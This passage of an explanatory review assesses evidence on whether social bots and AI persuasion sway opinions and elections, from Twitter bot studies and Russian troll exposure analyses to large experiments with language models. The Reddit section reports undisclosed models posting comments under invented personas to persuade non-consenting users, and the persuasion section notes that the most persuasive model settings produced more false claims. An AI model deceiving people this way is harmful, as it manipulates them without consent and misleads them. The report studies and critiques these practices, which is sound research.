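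Bots may also matter more in some parts of a debate than in the debate as a whole. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), a study of a Chilean referendum on replacing the constitution, found few bots under strict criteria, and their posts resembled other users' posts. But some communities in the network consisted mostly of bots and had many incoming links. Bots opposed to a new constitution formed large communities of their own, while those in favour were scattered among ordinary accounts, a difference that an average over all bots would hide.

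### False news and low-credibility websites

Two of the best-known studies of bots and misinformation, both published in 2018, seem to disagree. One of them, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral), examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, all of stories that fact-checkers had investigated. Its measures of each cascade included size (the number of users involved), depth (the greatest number of steps from the original tweet) and maximum breadth (the largest number of users at any one step). If 99 people retweet a post directly, the cascade has a size of 100, a depth of 1 and a maximum breadth of 99. If they retweet it one after another, the size is still 100, but the depth is 99 and the maximum breadth is 1.

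False stories spread further by all these measures. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people, and users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after adjusting for who had posted it.

Vosoughi and colleagues had removed likely bots before this analysis. When they put the bots back, both true and false stories spread faster, by roughly the same amount. The difference between true and false stories remained when they removed every cascade that a bot had started, and when they used a second detector. They concluded that false news spreads further because people are more likely to share it.

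Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, put much more emphasis on automation. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they collected 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations considered unreliable. In a random sample of accounts that had shared such links, 6 percent were likely bots, but these had sent 31 percent of the sample's tweets containing them. Among the most active sharers, 33 percent were likely bots. People retweeted links from bots almost as much as links from other people.

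Vosoughi and colleagues measured the advantage false stories had over true ones, while Shao and colleagues measured bots' share of the tweets about false stories. Bots could have a large share without causing the advantage. Suppose they sent as many tweets as people did about every story, true or false. Bots would then send half of the tweets about false stories, but the advantage of false stories over true ones would be the same without them.

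The two studies also used different data. Shao and colleagues included everything the unreliable websites published, most of which no fact-checker had examined. They also counted bots that reshared links first posted by people, which they say the other study had not considered.

Researchers still disagree about whether bots help falsehoods in particular. Shao and colleagues found that bot tweets were associated with a disproportionately large number of tweets by people for unreliable articles, but not for articles by fact-checkers, which might mean that they do. However, fact-checks are an unusual kind of true story, and Shao and colleagues left open whether ordinary reliable news follows the same pattern. In Pew's 2017 data, suspected bots also posted a large share of the links to mainstream news sites.

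The bots' effect on how far articles spread is also uncertain. Bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter, which Shao and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make it go viral. But software that posts every new article from a website will always be early, whether or not it helps the article spread. The 31 percent figure may also depend on very few accounts. The random sample appears to have had 915 accounts, so 6 percent would be about 55 likely bots.

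Shao and colleagues also simulated removing accounts from the retweet network one at a time. Removing the most influential accounts reduced the spread of unreliable articles fastest, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing the most bot-like accounts was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. The simulation assumes that nobody else would post the same links once the bots were removed.

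### Which users meet automated accounts

People choose whom to follow, so a survey of their feeds cannot separate the effect of Twitter from the effect of their own tastes. To avoid this problem, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, created 15 bot accounts, which they called drifters, and ran them from 10 July to 1 December 2019. A program made every drifter tweet, like, reply, follow and unfollow at random, using the same probabilities and without regard to politics.

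The drifters differed only in the first account they followed. Three started with a left-wing news source, three with a centre-left one, and so on to the three on the right, which started with @BreitbartNews. Chen and colleagues then used Botometer to score the accounts each drifter had come to follow.

Drifters that started on the left or the right followed more bot-like accounts than those that started in the centre. The right-wing drifters' contacts were slightly more bot-like than the left-wing drifters'. The right-wing group also received the most links to unreliable websites, which made up nearly 15 percent of the links in their feeds. Chen and colleagues found no strong or consistent political bias in how Twitter selected posts for the feeds, so these differences came mainly from the accounts the drifters were connected to.

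The drifters' random behaviour is a strength, because they could not choose accounts by their politics. But the difference between left and right is weak evidence. The statistical test treated several hundred followed accounts as separate observations, although they came from only three drifters on each side, and accounts in the same circle tend to resemble each other. Each group also started from a single source, so the right-wing result may reflect Breitbart's followers more than conservatives in general. If Botometer's errors differ by political side, that would also make the scores differ.

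Chance could also move a drifter far from its starting political position. One that started on the centre-right happened to follow @CNN and ended up connected mostly to liberals, while one that started on the centre-left gained many conservative contacts.

### Effects on the debate as a whole

Some newer studies look for changes in the conversation instead of counting retweets. Bulat and Hilbert (2025), in *Quantifying Bot Impact*, analysed about 395,000 tweets about the first Democratic presidential debate of 2019. They scored each tweet for anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust, and divided the tweets into sequences of 3,000. They then measured how much of a sequence's past a program needed to predict the next tweet's emotional level, and how uncertain that prediction remained.

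Both figures were higher where there were more bots, meaning the debate's emotional pattern was more complicated and harder to predict. This is surprising because most bots are so repetitive. The result is only an association, and a dramatic moment on stage could have both attracted bots and produced a wider range of reactions. The 650 sequences also come from only about 130 stretches of tweets, each analysed once for every emotion.

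*Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* found, as its title indicates, that bots made activists' posts more negative but did not make activists less involved. The title of a follow-up, *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), suggests that bots also weaken the ties between activists. If these findings hold up, bots could harm a movement without changing its members' opinions, and a study that measured only changes of opinion would miss that harm.

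### Why spread is not evidence of persuasion

Bots often repost things that are already popular. In Luceri and colleagues' data, liberal bots took 71 percent of their retweets from liberal people, and conservative bots took 52 percent of theirs from conservative people. *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019) found groups of Italian bots that retweeted the same prominent politicians, the largest of which supported the right. Two right-wing leaders had an unusually high share of bots among the accounts retweeting them. But other accounts were nearly as prominent in the network with fewer bots retweeting them, so bots were evidently not necessary for prominence.

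González-Bailón and De Domenico found that some news outlets were more prominent on Twitter than expected from their web audience. More bots retweeted these outlets, but so did more people. Bots' share of all the accounts retweeting an outlet was not connected to this extra prominence. Counting only the bots might have credited them with popularity that came just as much from people.

Most contact between bots and people also stays within one political side. A conservative who retweets a conservative bot probably agreed with the message already. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* (2023) estimated each bot's impact from its position in the network and found that the average bot promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact than other bots, probably because so many of its followers already shared its politics. Bots could still make supporters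 angrier or more likely to vote, but a retweet is not evidence of either.

For the same reason, contact with bots can predict people's opinions without the bots having shaped them. *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media* identified the accounts that best predicted which side a user was on, and found bots among them. A user who follows a bot called "Bikers4Trump" probably supports Trump, but may well have supported him before following the bot.

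These measures can also miss persuasion. Somebody might read a bot's post and decide to stay at home on election day without retweeting anything. González-Bailón and De Domenico acknowledge that their data cannot show effects on opinions. They write that researchers would have to survey the same people more than once and combine the answers with Twitter data to find those effects.

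## Testing whether exposure changes attitudes and votes

To find out whether bots persuade people, researchers need to know what those people would have thought if they had never seen the bots' posts. Researchers can't observe this, so they estimate it from a record of which posts reached each person, that person's attitudes before and after, and a comparison group of similar people the posts did not reach.

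The comparison group is necessary because opinions change during a campaign anyway. Suppose people with a bot's posts in their feeds rated a candidate at 60 out of 100 in April and 66 in October, while similar people without the posts went from 60 to 65. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (66 − 60) − (65 − 60) = 1 point

This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the posts. That is reasonable if researchers randomly choose who receives the posts, but less so if people choose whom to follow, as Twitter users did. Sending propaganda to randomly chosen voters during a real election would be unethical, so the evidence comes from observational studies of real campaigns and from experiments with milder material.

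### Russian trolls and the 2016 vote

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined repeated surveys with Twitter data from the 2016 American election. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April and the end of October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. Respondents also gave their Twitter names, and the researchers collected all posts from the accounts these respondents followed over eight months, about 1.2 billion posts. They then used Twitter's lists of Internet Research Agency accounts to pick out the posts by Russian trolls.

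Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one IRA post in their feeds during those months. Among the respondents, 1 percent received 70 percent of the IRA posts, and 10 percent received 98 percent. By these figures, about 15 people received some 470,000 posts in total, while the least exposed 90 percent received roughly ten each in eight months.

In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The IRA average overstates typical exposure, because the median respondent received no IRA posts in any week of that month.

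Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans received, on average, about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents did. Exposure also rose with attachment to the Republican Party when Eady and colleagues analysed the logarithm of each person's exposure, which gives less weight to the few heavily exposed people who could account for much of the gap in averages. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts, so few respondents needed to follow an IRA account to receive its posts.

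The surveys asked for opinions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on scales from 0 to 100. Respondents also placed themselves on a scale of ideology, and placed Trump and Clinton on all nine scales. The distance between the two candidates indicated how polarised the respondent thought they were. Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more IRA posts in their feeds had changed more:

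change in attitude = *a* + *b* × log(IRA posts + 1) + error

A positive *b* would mean that exposure was associated with movement towards Trump's positions or with greater perceived polarisation. The study found no meaningful relationship with either, whether it measured exposure by the number of posts a person received or only by whether they received any. Comparing each respondent's answers over time removes the influence of fixed factors, such as upbringing, but not of things that changed during the campaign, such as a growing enthusiasm for Trump that led somebody to follow more of his supporters.

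For votes, the researchers compared each respondent's preference between Clinton and Trump in April with their vote in November. They then used the model to predict the outcome with actual exposure and with none. The predicted vote for Trump was 0.18 percentage points lower with exposure, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. Two other measures, one of which also covered abstentions and third-party votes, both showed a fall of about 0.4 points.

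The estimates are negative, but their intervals include zero, so they don't show that the trolls hurt Trump. The scoring may also have pulled the estimates down. Respondents scored 1 if they moved from Clinton to Trump, −1 if they moved the other way, and 0 if they did not move. Those who already preferred Trump in April could therefore score only 0 or −1, and the IRA's posts went mostly to Republicans. Eady and colleagues obtained equivalent results from a model that accounted directly for April preference, so this is less of a concern.

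### What a result near zero can rule out

A study can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it has too little data. To separate these possibilities, Eady and colleagues used equivalence tests. The researcher decides how large an effect would have to be to matter, then runs one test for a positive effect at least that large and another for a negative one. If the data reject both, the researcher concludes that the effect lies between the two limits. With the usual 5 percent standard for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval fits inside the limits.

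In the hypothetical results below, the limits are −0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Estimate | 90% interval | Significant effect? | Effect above 0.2 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | No | No |

Both rows would appear in a newspaper as "no effect", but only the first result is evidence that the effect is small.

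Eady and colleagues tested 18 attitude outcomes, covering positions and perceived polarisation on the eight issues and on ideology. For 17 of them, they could rule out a relationship with exposure larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The typical estimate was about 0.05.

This makes a large effect on attitudes unlikely, but with a limit of 0.2, the tests could not exclude an effect several times as large as that of professional advertising. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted television advertisements shifted positions on issues by around 0.01 standard deviations. Even a modest effect is doubtful, though, because ten posts in eight months is very little exposure, and most of the posts went to people who probably supported Trump already.

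The study also could not establish cause and effect, because people were not randomly assigned to see the posts, and it relied on Twitter to identify the IRA's accounts. It covered only the text of posts on Twitter, so its findings don't apply to Facebook or to the hacking of Democratic emails. The researchers knew which posts were available in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. This is less of a problem for estimating the effect of the whole campaign than for estimating the effect of reading a post, which could be larger.

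The study's main limit as evidence about bots is that people ran the IRA's accounts, although software sent many of their tweets. An automated account belonging to an American consultant or hobbyist would have counted as an ordinary user. The study is therefore good evidence about one foreign operator but only indirect evidence about political bots in general.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have done most of its damage indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked and thereby weakening their trust in elections. They could not test this with their surveys because the IRA's role became widely known only later.

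### Contact with the trolls in late 2017

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) examined the same organisation, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a year after the election. They had surveyed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter then gave them the identities of 4,256 IRA accounts, so they could check who had contact with one between the surveys. Contact included liking or retweeting an IRA post, following an IRA account, and having a friend who mentioned one.

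They measured six outcomes:

- how warmly people rated the other party
- whether they would mind its members as colleagues, friends or in-laws
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten questions about policy
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

Contact with the IRA had no significant effect on any of them. People with one-sided networks and a strong interest in politics were the most likely to have had contact, and they are probably the hardest to persuade. Only about 0.1 percent of these people's likes, mentions and retweets involved IRA accounts.

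The main comparison was between 44 people who had their first contact during that month and 1,106 who had none. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of averages has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.43 standard deviations or larger. The statistical model that Bail and colleagues used may have been able to detect somewhat smaller effects, but the result still rules out much less than the 2016 study does.

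To get larger groups, they used YouGov's records of the same people's ideology from February 2016 to April 2018, which included 213 people with at least one contact and 67 with three or more. They again found no effect, even when they counted only direct contact such as liking or retweeting. But ideology was the only outcome available for the whole period, and it rarely changes quickly.

The two studies of the IRA also show that the comparison group of 1,106 people "without contact" probably included some who had received IRA posts. Retweets were the main way that IRA posts reached people in 2016, but Bail and colleagues could not see when a friend had retweeted one, because Twitter had deleted those retweets. Including these people in the comparison group would make any real difference between the groups look smaller. Bail and colleagues tested how much the missing data could matter and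 concluded that it was unlikely to change their findings.

Some evidence does suggest an effect. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper in which users tweeted with a different frequency and tone after IRA accounts contacted them. The working paper reports this as a correlation. The trolls may have approached people who were just becoming more involved in politics, and people may tweet differently without changing their beliefs.

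### Paying people to follow a bot from the other side

Researchers can avoid self-selection by running accounts themselves and randomly choosing who sees their posts. The 1,239 people in the IRA study had originally taken part in an experiment of this kind. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot for Democrats retweeted conservative politicians, commentators and organisations, and the bot for Republicans retweeted liberal ones. Each bot retweeted 24 times a day, and participants did not know in advance what it would post.

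The bots also tweeted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it before a weekly quiz. Participants could earn up to $18 more by naming the animal and answering questions about the tweets, so the researchers could see who was paying attention.

The outcome was the average answer to ten policy questions on a seven-point scale. Republicans invited to follow the liberal bot became 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than Republicans in the comparison group. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which was not statistically significant.

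The paper also gives a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly. Only 57 percent of the invited Republicans followed the bot throughout, and dividing the overall difference of 0.12 points by 57 percent gives about 0.2, close to the researchers' estimate for those followers. The 0.60 estimate attributes the whole difference to even fewer people in much the same way. It is right only if the 121 Republicans who answered some of the questions correctly did not change at all, which seems unlikely.

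Bail and colleagues noted that the Republicans could have been reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the elite figures the bot retweeted, though their experiment is often cited as evidence that opposing views backfire. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, however, mentions a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the opposing side reduced people's dislike of that side. Both results can be right, since the first is about opinions on policy and the second is about feelings toward people.

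If the Republican result does apply to political bots, a bot that reached the other side could strengthen its opponents. We can't tell from this result what happens when people follow a bot whose posts they agree with, which is far more common outside experiments.

### Experiments that measured behaviour

Other researchers have used their own accounts to test whether they could change people's behavior on Twitter. None of these experiments measured political attitudes or votes, but they show how strangers respond to an account they did not ask to hear from.

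In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) looked for white men who had directed a racist slur at another user, then sent them a tweet saying that their behaviour was unacceptable. Each sending account appeared to belong to a white or black man and had either many followers or few. Munger calls these accounts bots, although choosing the recipients took a lot of manual work. He measured how often the men used the slur afterwards.

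Only the white account with many followers significantly reduced it. The 50 men who heard from that account used the word an estimated 186 fewer times over the next month, or about four fewer uses each. Among men who were not fully anonymous, harassment increased after a rebuke from the black account with few followers. One tweet can evidently affect behaviour for weeks, but the sender's apparent identity mattered as much as the message. Where bots are concerned, this is more worrying than most of the other findings, because an operator can invent any identity and buy followers. However, the tweet was a personal rebuke, which is harder to ignore than a slogan in a feed.

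In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) tested whether several bots are more effective than one. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 bots that together gained about 25,000 followers. The bots then introduced eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger, and the researchers measured whether users retweeted them.

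The researchers, who included Ferrara, compared two explanations. In simple contagion, each post has the same chance of success, regardless of who sends it. If a user sees a post with probability *q* and retweets after seeing it with probability *ρ*, the chance that the user retweets at least once after *N* posts is:

P(retweet) = 1 − (1 − ρq)^N

In complex contagion, the chance depends on how many different accounts the posts come from, and rises quickly once that number nears a threshold. Ten posts from one bot would then have less effect than two posts from each of five bots. Complex contagion fitted the data much better.

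This would explain why the operator of the 2010 bots that attacked Chris Coons tried to make it look as if several independent people were sharing the news. But the number of bots a user followed was not random. The bots gained followers by following people who tend to follow back, and people who follow strangers back may also retweet more readily. Mønsted and colleagues acknowledge that other bots tend to follow back too, so some of the accounts that retweeted may have been bots. A hashtag about flu shots is also much easier to pass on than a new opinion about a candidate.

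*Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, with 28,457 American Twitter users who mostly tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. For two weeks in early 2023, 28 bots replied to a random selection of these users. Each reply combined a comment on the user's tweet, written by GPT-2 (an early language model), with a link to a reliable news site and a suggestion to follow the site.

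The researchers counted how many news accounts people followed and how often they liked or shared news and political posts. Users who heard from the bots followed slightly more news accounts, and those who heard from bots with female names also liked slightly more news. The increase in liking news occurred only among people who already tweeted about politics. The bots had no effect on posting or liking political content, and they received only 241 replies. A current model would write much better replies than GPT-2, so the experiment may understate what such bots could achieve today.

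In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) used 12 bots to correct people who had shared false political stories. Half of the bots presented themselves as Democrats and half as Republicans. Before correcting some users, the bot followed them and liked three of their tweets. The experiment measured whether users replied to, liked or retweeted the correction, or deleted the false story.

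Belonging to the same party as the bot made no difference by itself. Among users who did belong to its party, the share who reacted rose by 6.6 percentage points if the bot followed them before correcting them. Most of the increase came from people who rejected the correction, so engagement in this experiment did not mean persuasion. The sample was too small to establish that a prior connection provoked rejection more than acceptance.

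The bots also failed to deliver 18 percent of the corrections when they had first followed someone from the other party, compared with 4 to 6 percent in the other groups. Martel and colleagues think many of these users had blocked the bot. They cite a later experiment, *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (2024), in which bots of different parties followed randomly chosen people. Users blocked bots from the other party 12 times as often as bots from their own. Blocking limits a bot's chances of persuading opponents. It also biases the comparison between groups in an experiment, because the people most hostile to the bot drop out of only one group.

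### Activists who replied to bots

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) came closer to testing real bots in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, the study that found bots made activists' posts more negative. They examined tweets about the protest group Extinction Rebellion from late 2019 and matched 303 people who had replied to a bot or commented on its tweets with 184 similar users who had not. They then compared how each group's tweets changed between the 30 days before the contact and the 30 days after, using the same subtraction as in the example at the start of this section.

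The change in tone was clearest among supporters of the protests and people with neutral views, while opponents were unaffected. People tweeted more after contact with bots that resembled known political ones, and less after contact with other bots. The researchers also used ChatGPT to judge whether each person supported the protests, and found no difference in how support changed between people who had contact with a bot and the matched users. About 7 percent of the first group switched sides, compared with 6 percent of the second.

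The bots may not have caused the change in tone, though. People choose when to reply, often because something has annoyed them, so a reply could mark the start of a bad mood that had another cause. The detection is also doubtful, because the researchers classed 48 percent of all accounts in the debate as bots. If many of those were people, some of the encounters counted as contact with bots were ordinary arguments between people. The results did hold at several cut-offs for classing an account as a bot.

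### Persuasion by language models

Since 2024, researchers have run very large experiments in which a language model is used to try to change people's minds. Unlike the Twitter studies, these experiments randomly assign participants, keep a full record of what each person was shown, and measure attitudes immediately before and after.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with the model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. Conversations with the leading models shifted average agreement by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on this scale still disagrees with the statement, so the shift is not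 the percentage of people who changed sides.

Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. These messages shifted attitudes by about 7 points, but conversations with the same models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their finding on conversation contradicts smaller studies, but their large sample made it easier to detect a difference of three points. The two teams' findings on tailoring are closer, since personal information about the participant added less than half a point in the larger study.

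The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and the most persuasive settings tended to produce more false ones. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

Attitudes towards candidates seem harder to change than attitudes towards policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot two months before the 2024 election. Conversations promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and conversations promoting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar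 experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around 10 points. The effects were presumably smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people persuade others on British policy issues. The people ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to finalists and semifinalists in major international debating competitions, who could win prizes of up to £1,000.

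| Who did the persuading | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13.9 points |

The AI figure is an average over the first two of the paper's four experiments. No individual person clearly did better than the models.

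In the test most relevant to social media, the models had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about a minute and a half before each one. Their usual messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. The restricted models were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. A standard tweet has room for about 50 words, so a bot on X would lose much of the models' advantage over skilled people. It might still shift opinions, since the restricted models shifted them by nearly 10 points, though over an average of more than six exchanges with the same person.

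### How long the effects last

A shift measured immediately after a conversation can affect an election only if it lasts until people vote. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer, surveying 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen by about 85 percent, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). It is impressive that a single conversation still had a measurable effect after so long. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be chance.

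In the same paper's test of behaviour, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A model that persuades people to act immediately may therefore not influence what they do later, so the immediate effect is a better guide to a donation button or an online petition than to a vote weeks away.

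### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested language models on users of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users had not agreed to take part. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that language models had written them. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

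The researchers measured how often the person who posted the opinion awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a comment that changed their view. In a draft paper, they reported that the models earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human users.

When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, its members were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. Users had not consented to the experiment with fact-checking bots either, but the corrections in it were accurate, and the main deception was hiding that a bot had sent them. On Reddit, the models used false life stories in their arguments.

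The test shows that undisclosed bots can win arguments with real users on a real platform. The figure of three to six times is much less reliable. Human users choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so it isn't fair to compare their comments with those of a model instructed to persuade. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say in public that day, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. The people on this forum had asked others to change their minds, so they were unusually easy to engage.

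### Why a bot in a feed has a harder task

Participants in the survey experiments had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers paid them. They had to send at least two messages, and most sent more. Twitter users, however, can scroll past a bot without noticing it, and very few people answered the news bots.

This can outweigh any difference in persuasiveness. Suppose a bot replies to 10,000 people, 100 of them have a long conversation with it, and each of those 100 shifts by 10 points. The average shift among the 10,000 is 0.1 points. If 14 percent of that shift remains several months later, as in the 2026 study, the average falls to 0.014 points. Doubling the number of people willing to talk to the bot would raise the average as much as doubling its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive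 messages are.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) describes an experiment closer to what most bots do. Participants read one message on one of ten issues, written by one of 24 models, and did not reply. The gains in persuasion shrank as models got larger. But unlike people scrolling through a feed, participants first had to pass an attention test.

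The experiments also reach different people than political bots do. Bots mostly reach people who already agree with their messages. In the experiments, researchers assign positions at random, so many participants hear arguments against their own view, and these participants' opinions can shift furthest toward the position being argued. In some of the experiments, the researchers also chose issues on which opinion was fairly evenly spread, whereas most voters have already made up their minds about a presidential candidate.

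Suspicion of political bias can also make a bot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. A bot account with a name like "Bikers4Trump" makes its bias obvious. A neutral profile would hide the bias, but the bot would lose the shared identity that makes supporters follow it.

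In other respects, the experiments could understate what bots can do. They mostly test a single conversation with a stranger, whereas a bot can stay in a person's feed for months, pose as a friend or neighbour, and have dozens of other bots agree with it. The experiment with 39 bots suggests that hearing from several accounts has more effect than hearing from one, at least on whether people pass on a hashtag. Nobody has randomly assigned voters to months of contact with a network of language-model bots, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so ethically during an election.

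## From individual effects to election results

An effect on voters changes who wins only if it is larger than the winner's lead. For a two-candidate race, the calculation is:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters exposed × share of exposed voters who switch

The 2 is needed because each switcher takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The share who switch is net of people who switch in the opposite direction.

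Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 0.77 points, or about 22,700 votes, so his lead would have vanished if about 11,400 of his voters had chosen Clinton. Suppose that bots reached 10 percent of the state's voters. To have produced the whole lead, they must have moved 0.77 ÷ (2 × 0.10), or about 3.9 percent, of those voters from Clinton to Trump. A Clinton supporter who stayed at home cost her only one vote, so the bots would have had to keep about twice as many people from voting:

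| Share of voters exposed | Share of them who had to switch | Share of them who had to stay at home instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.5% | 77% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 21% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The 21 percent row matches the share of American adults who used Twitter in 2016, according to a Pew figure that Eady and colleagues cite. They also cite experiments in which online advertisements and campaign videos changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. At 10 percent exposure, bots would have had to be more than five times as effective as those advertisements and videos.

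The required share is higher still if the bots mostly reached people who already agreed with them. If 80 percent of the exposed voters already supported Trump, only the other 20 percent could switch to him, and about 19 percent of them would have had to switch.

### The Russian trolls and Wisconsin's margin

Eady and colleagues compared the effect of the Internet Research Agency's trolls with Trump's 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. In 95 percent of their simulations, exposure to the trolls raised the vote for Trump by less than 0.7 points. His leads in Michigan (0.23 points) and Pennsylvania (0.72) were in fact smaller, but Clinton needed all three states to win the presidency, so Wisconsin is still the right test.

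The comparison overlooks that each vote switched from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes. The study measured net switching, so 0.7 points would change the margin by 1.4 points, nearly twice Trump's 0.77-point lead. Even before doubling, the upper end of the study's 90 percent interval, 0.78 points, is larger than that lead.

But the comparison also treats Twitter users as if they were the whole electorate. All the respondents used Twitter, and most voters did not. If Twitter users were 21 percent of voters and the trolls' tweets affected nobody else, the largest change in the margin consistent with the interval would be:

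2 × 0.78 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 points

This is less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin. The upper limit would have reached 0.77 only if Twitter users had made up about half of the state's voters. The paper's conclusion therefore holds, although its own comparison does not establish it. The calculation still relies on a national sample and an observational study, which could have missed an effect for reasons its interval does not reflect.

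### The claim that bots added 3.23 points

The best-known estimate of a decisive effect comes from the 2018 working paper by Gorodnichenko and colleagues. It credited bots with 1.76 percentage points of the vote to leave the European Union and linked them to 3.23 points of the American vote. The researchers arrived at these figures in four steps:

1. They divided tweets by side and counted those from bots and people in every ten-minute interval.
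2. They estimated how many extra tweets people posted after an unexpected rise in bot tweets. An extra tweet from a Leave bot was followed by about two extra tweets from Leave supporters, and one from a Remain bot by about 0.7 from Remain supporters. The response faded within two to four hours.
3. They removed the unexpected bot activity from the model and recalculated people's tweets. This gave an estimate of each side's share of those tweets without bots on the day before the vote.
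4. They multiplied the change in that share by the relationship between tweets and votes across British regions or American states. A region with one percentage point more Leave tweets, for instance, had 0.85 points more Leave votes.

For the two votes, the last step was:

Brexit: (62.76 − 60.69) × 0.85 = 1.76 points for Leave

United States: (48.42 − 53.89) × 0.59 = −3.23 points for Trump

The American result is negative because Trump's share of people's tweets was lower with bots than without them, so by this calculation the bots helped Clinton. The working paper states this in a parenthesis, but its summing-up says only that bots could account for 3.23 points of "the actual vote". Several news outlets reversed the direction. The National's *Twitter bots may have helped Trump and Brexit, study says* reported that bots might explain 3.23 points of Trump's vote, and Metro wrote that they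 might have been influential enough to sway the election to him. Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) got the direction right.

Neither figure would have changed the winner. Leave received 51.9 percent, and subtracting 1.76 points leaves 50.1, still a majority. Trump received about 48.9 percent of the two-party vote, and adding 3.23 points would have given him the popular vote as well as the presidency. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers nevertheless described the effect as "likely marginal but possibly large enough to affect voting outcomes".

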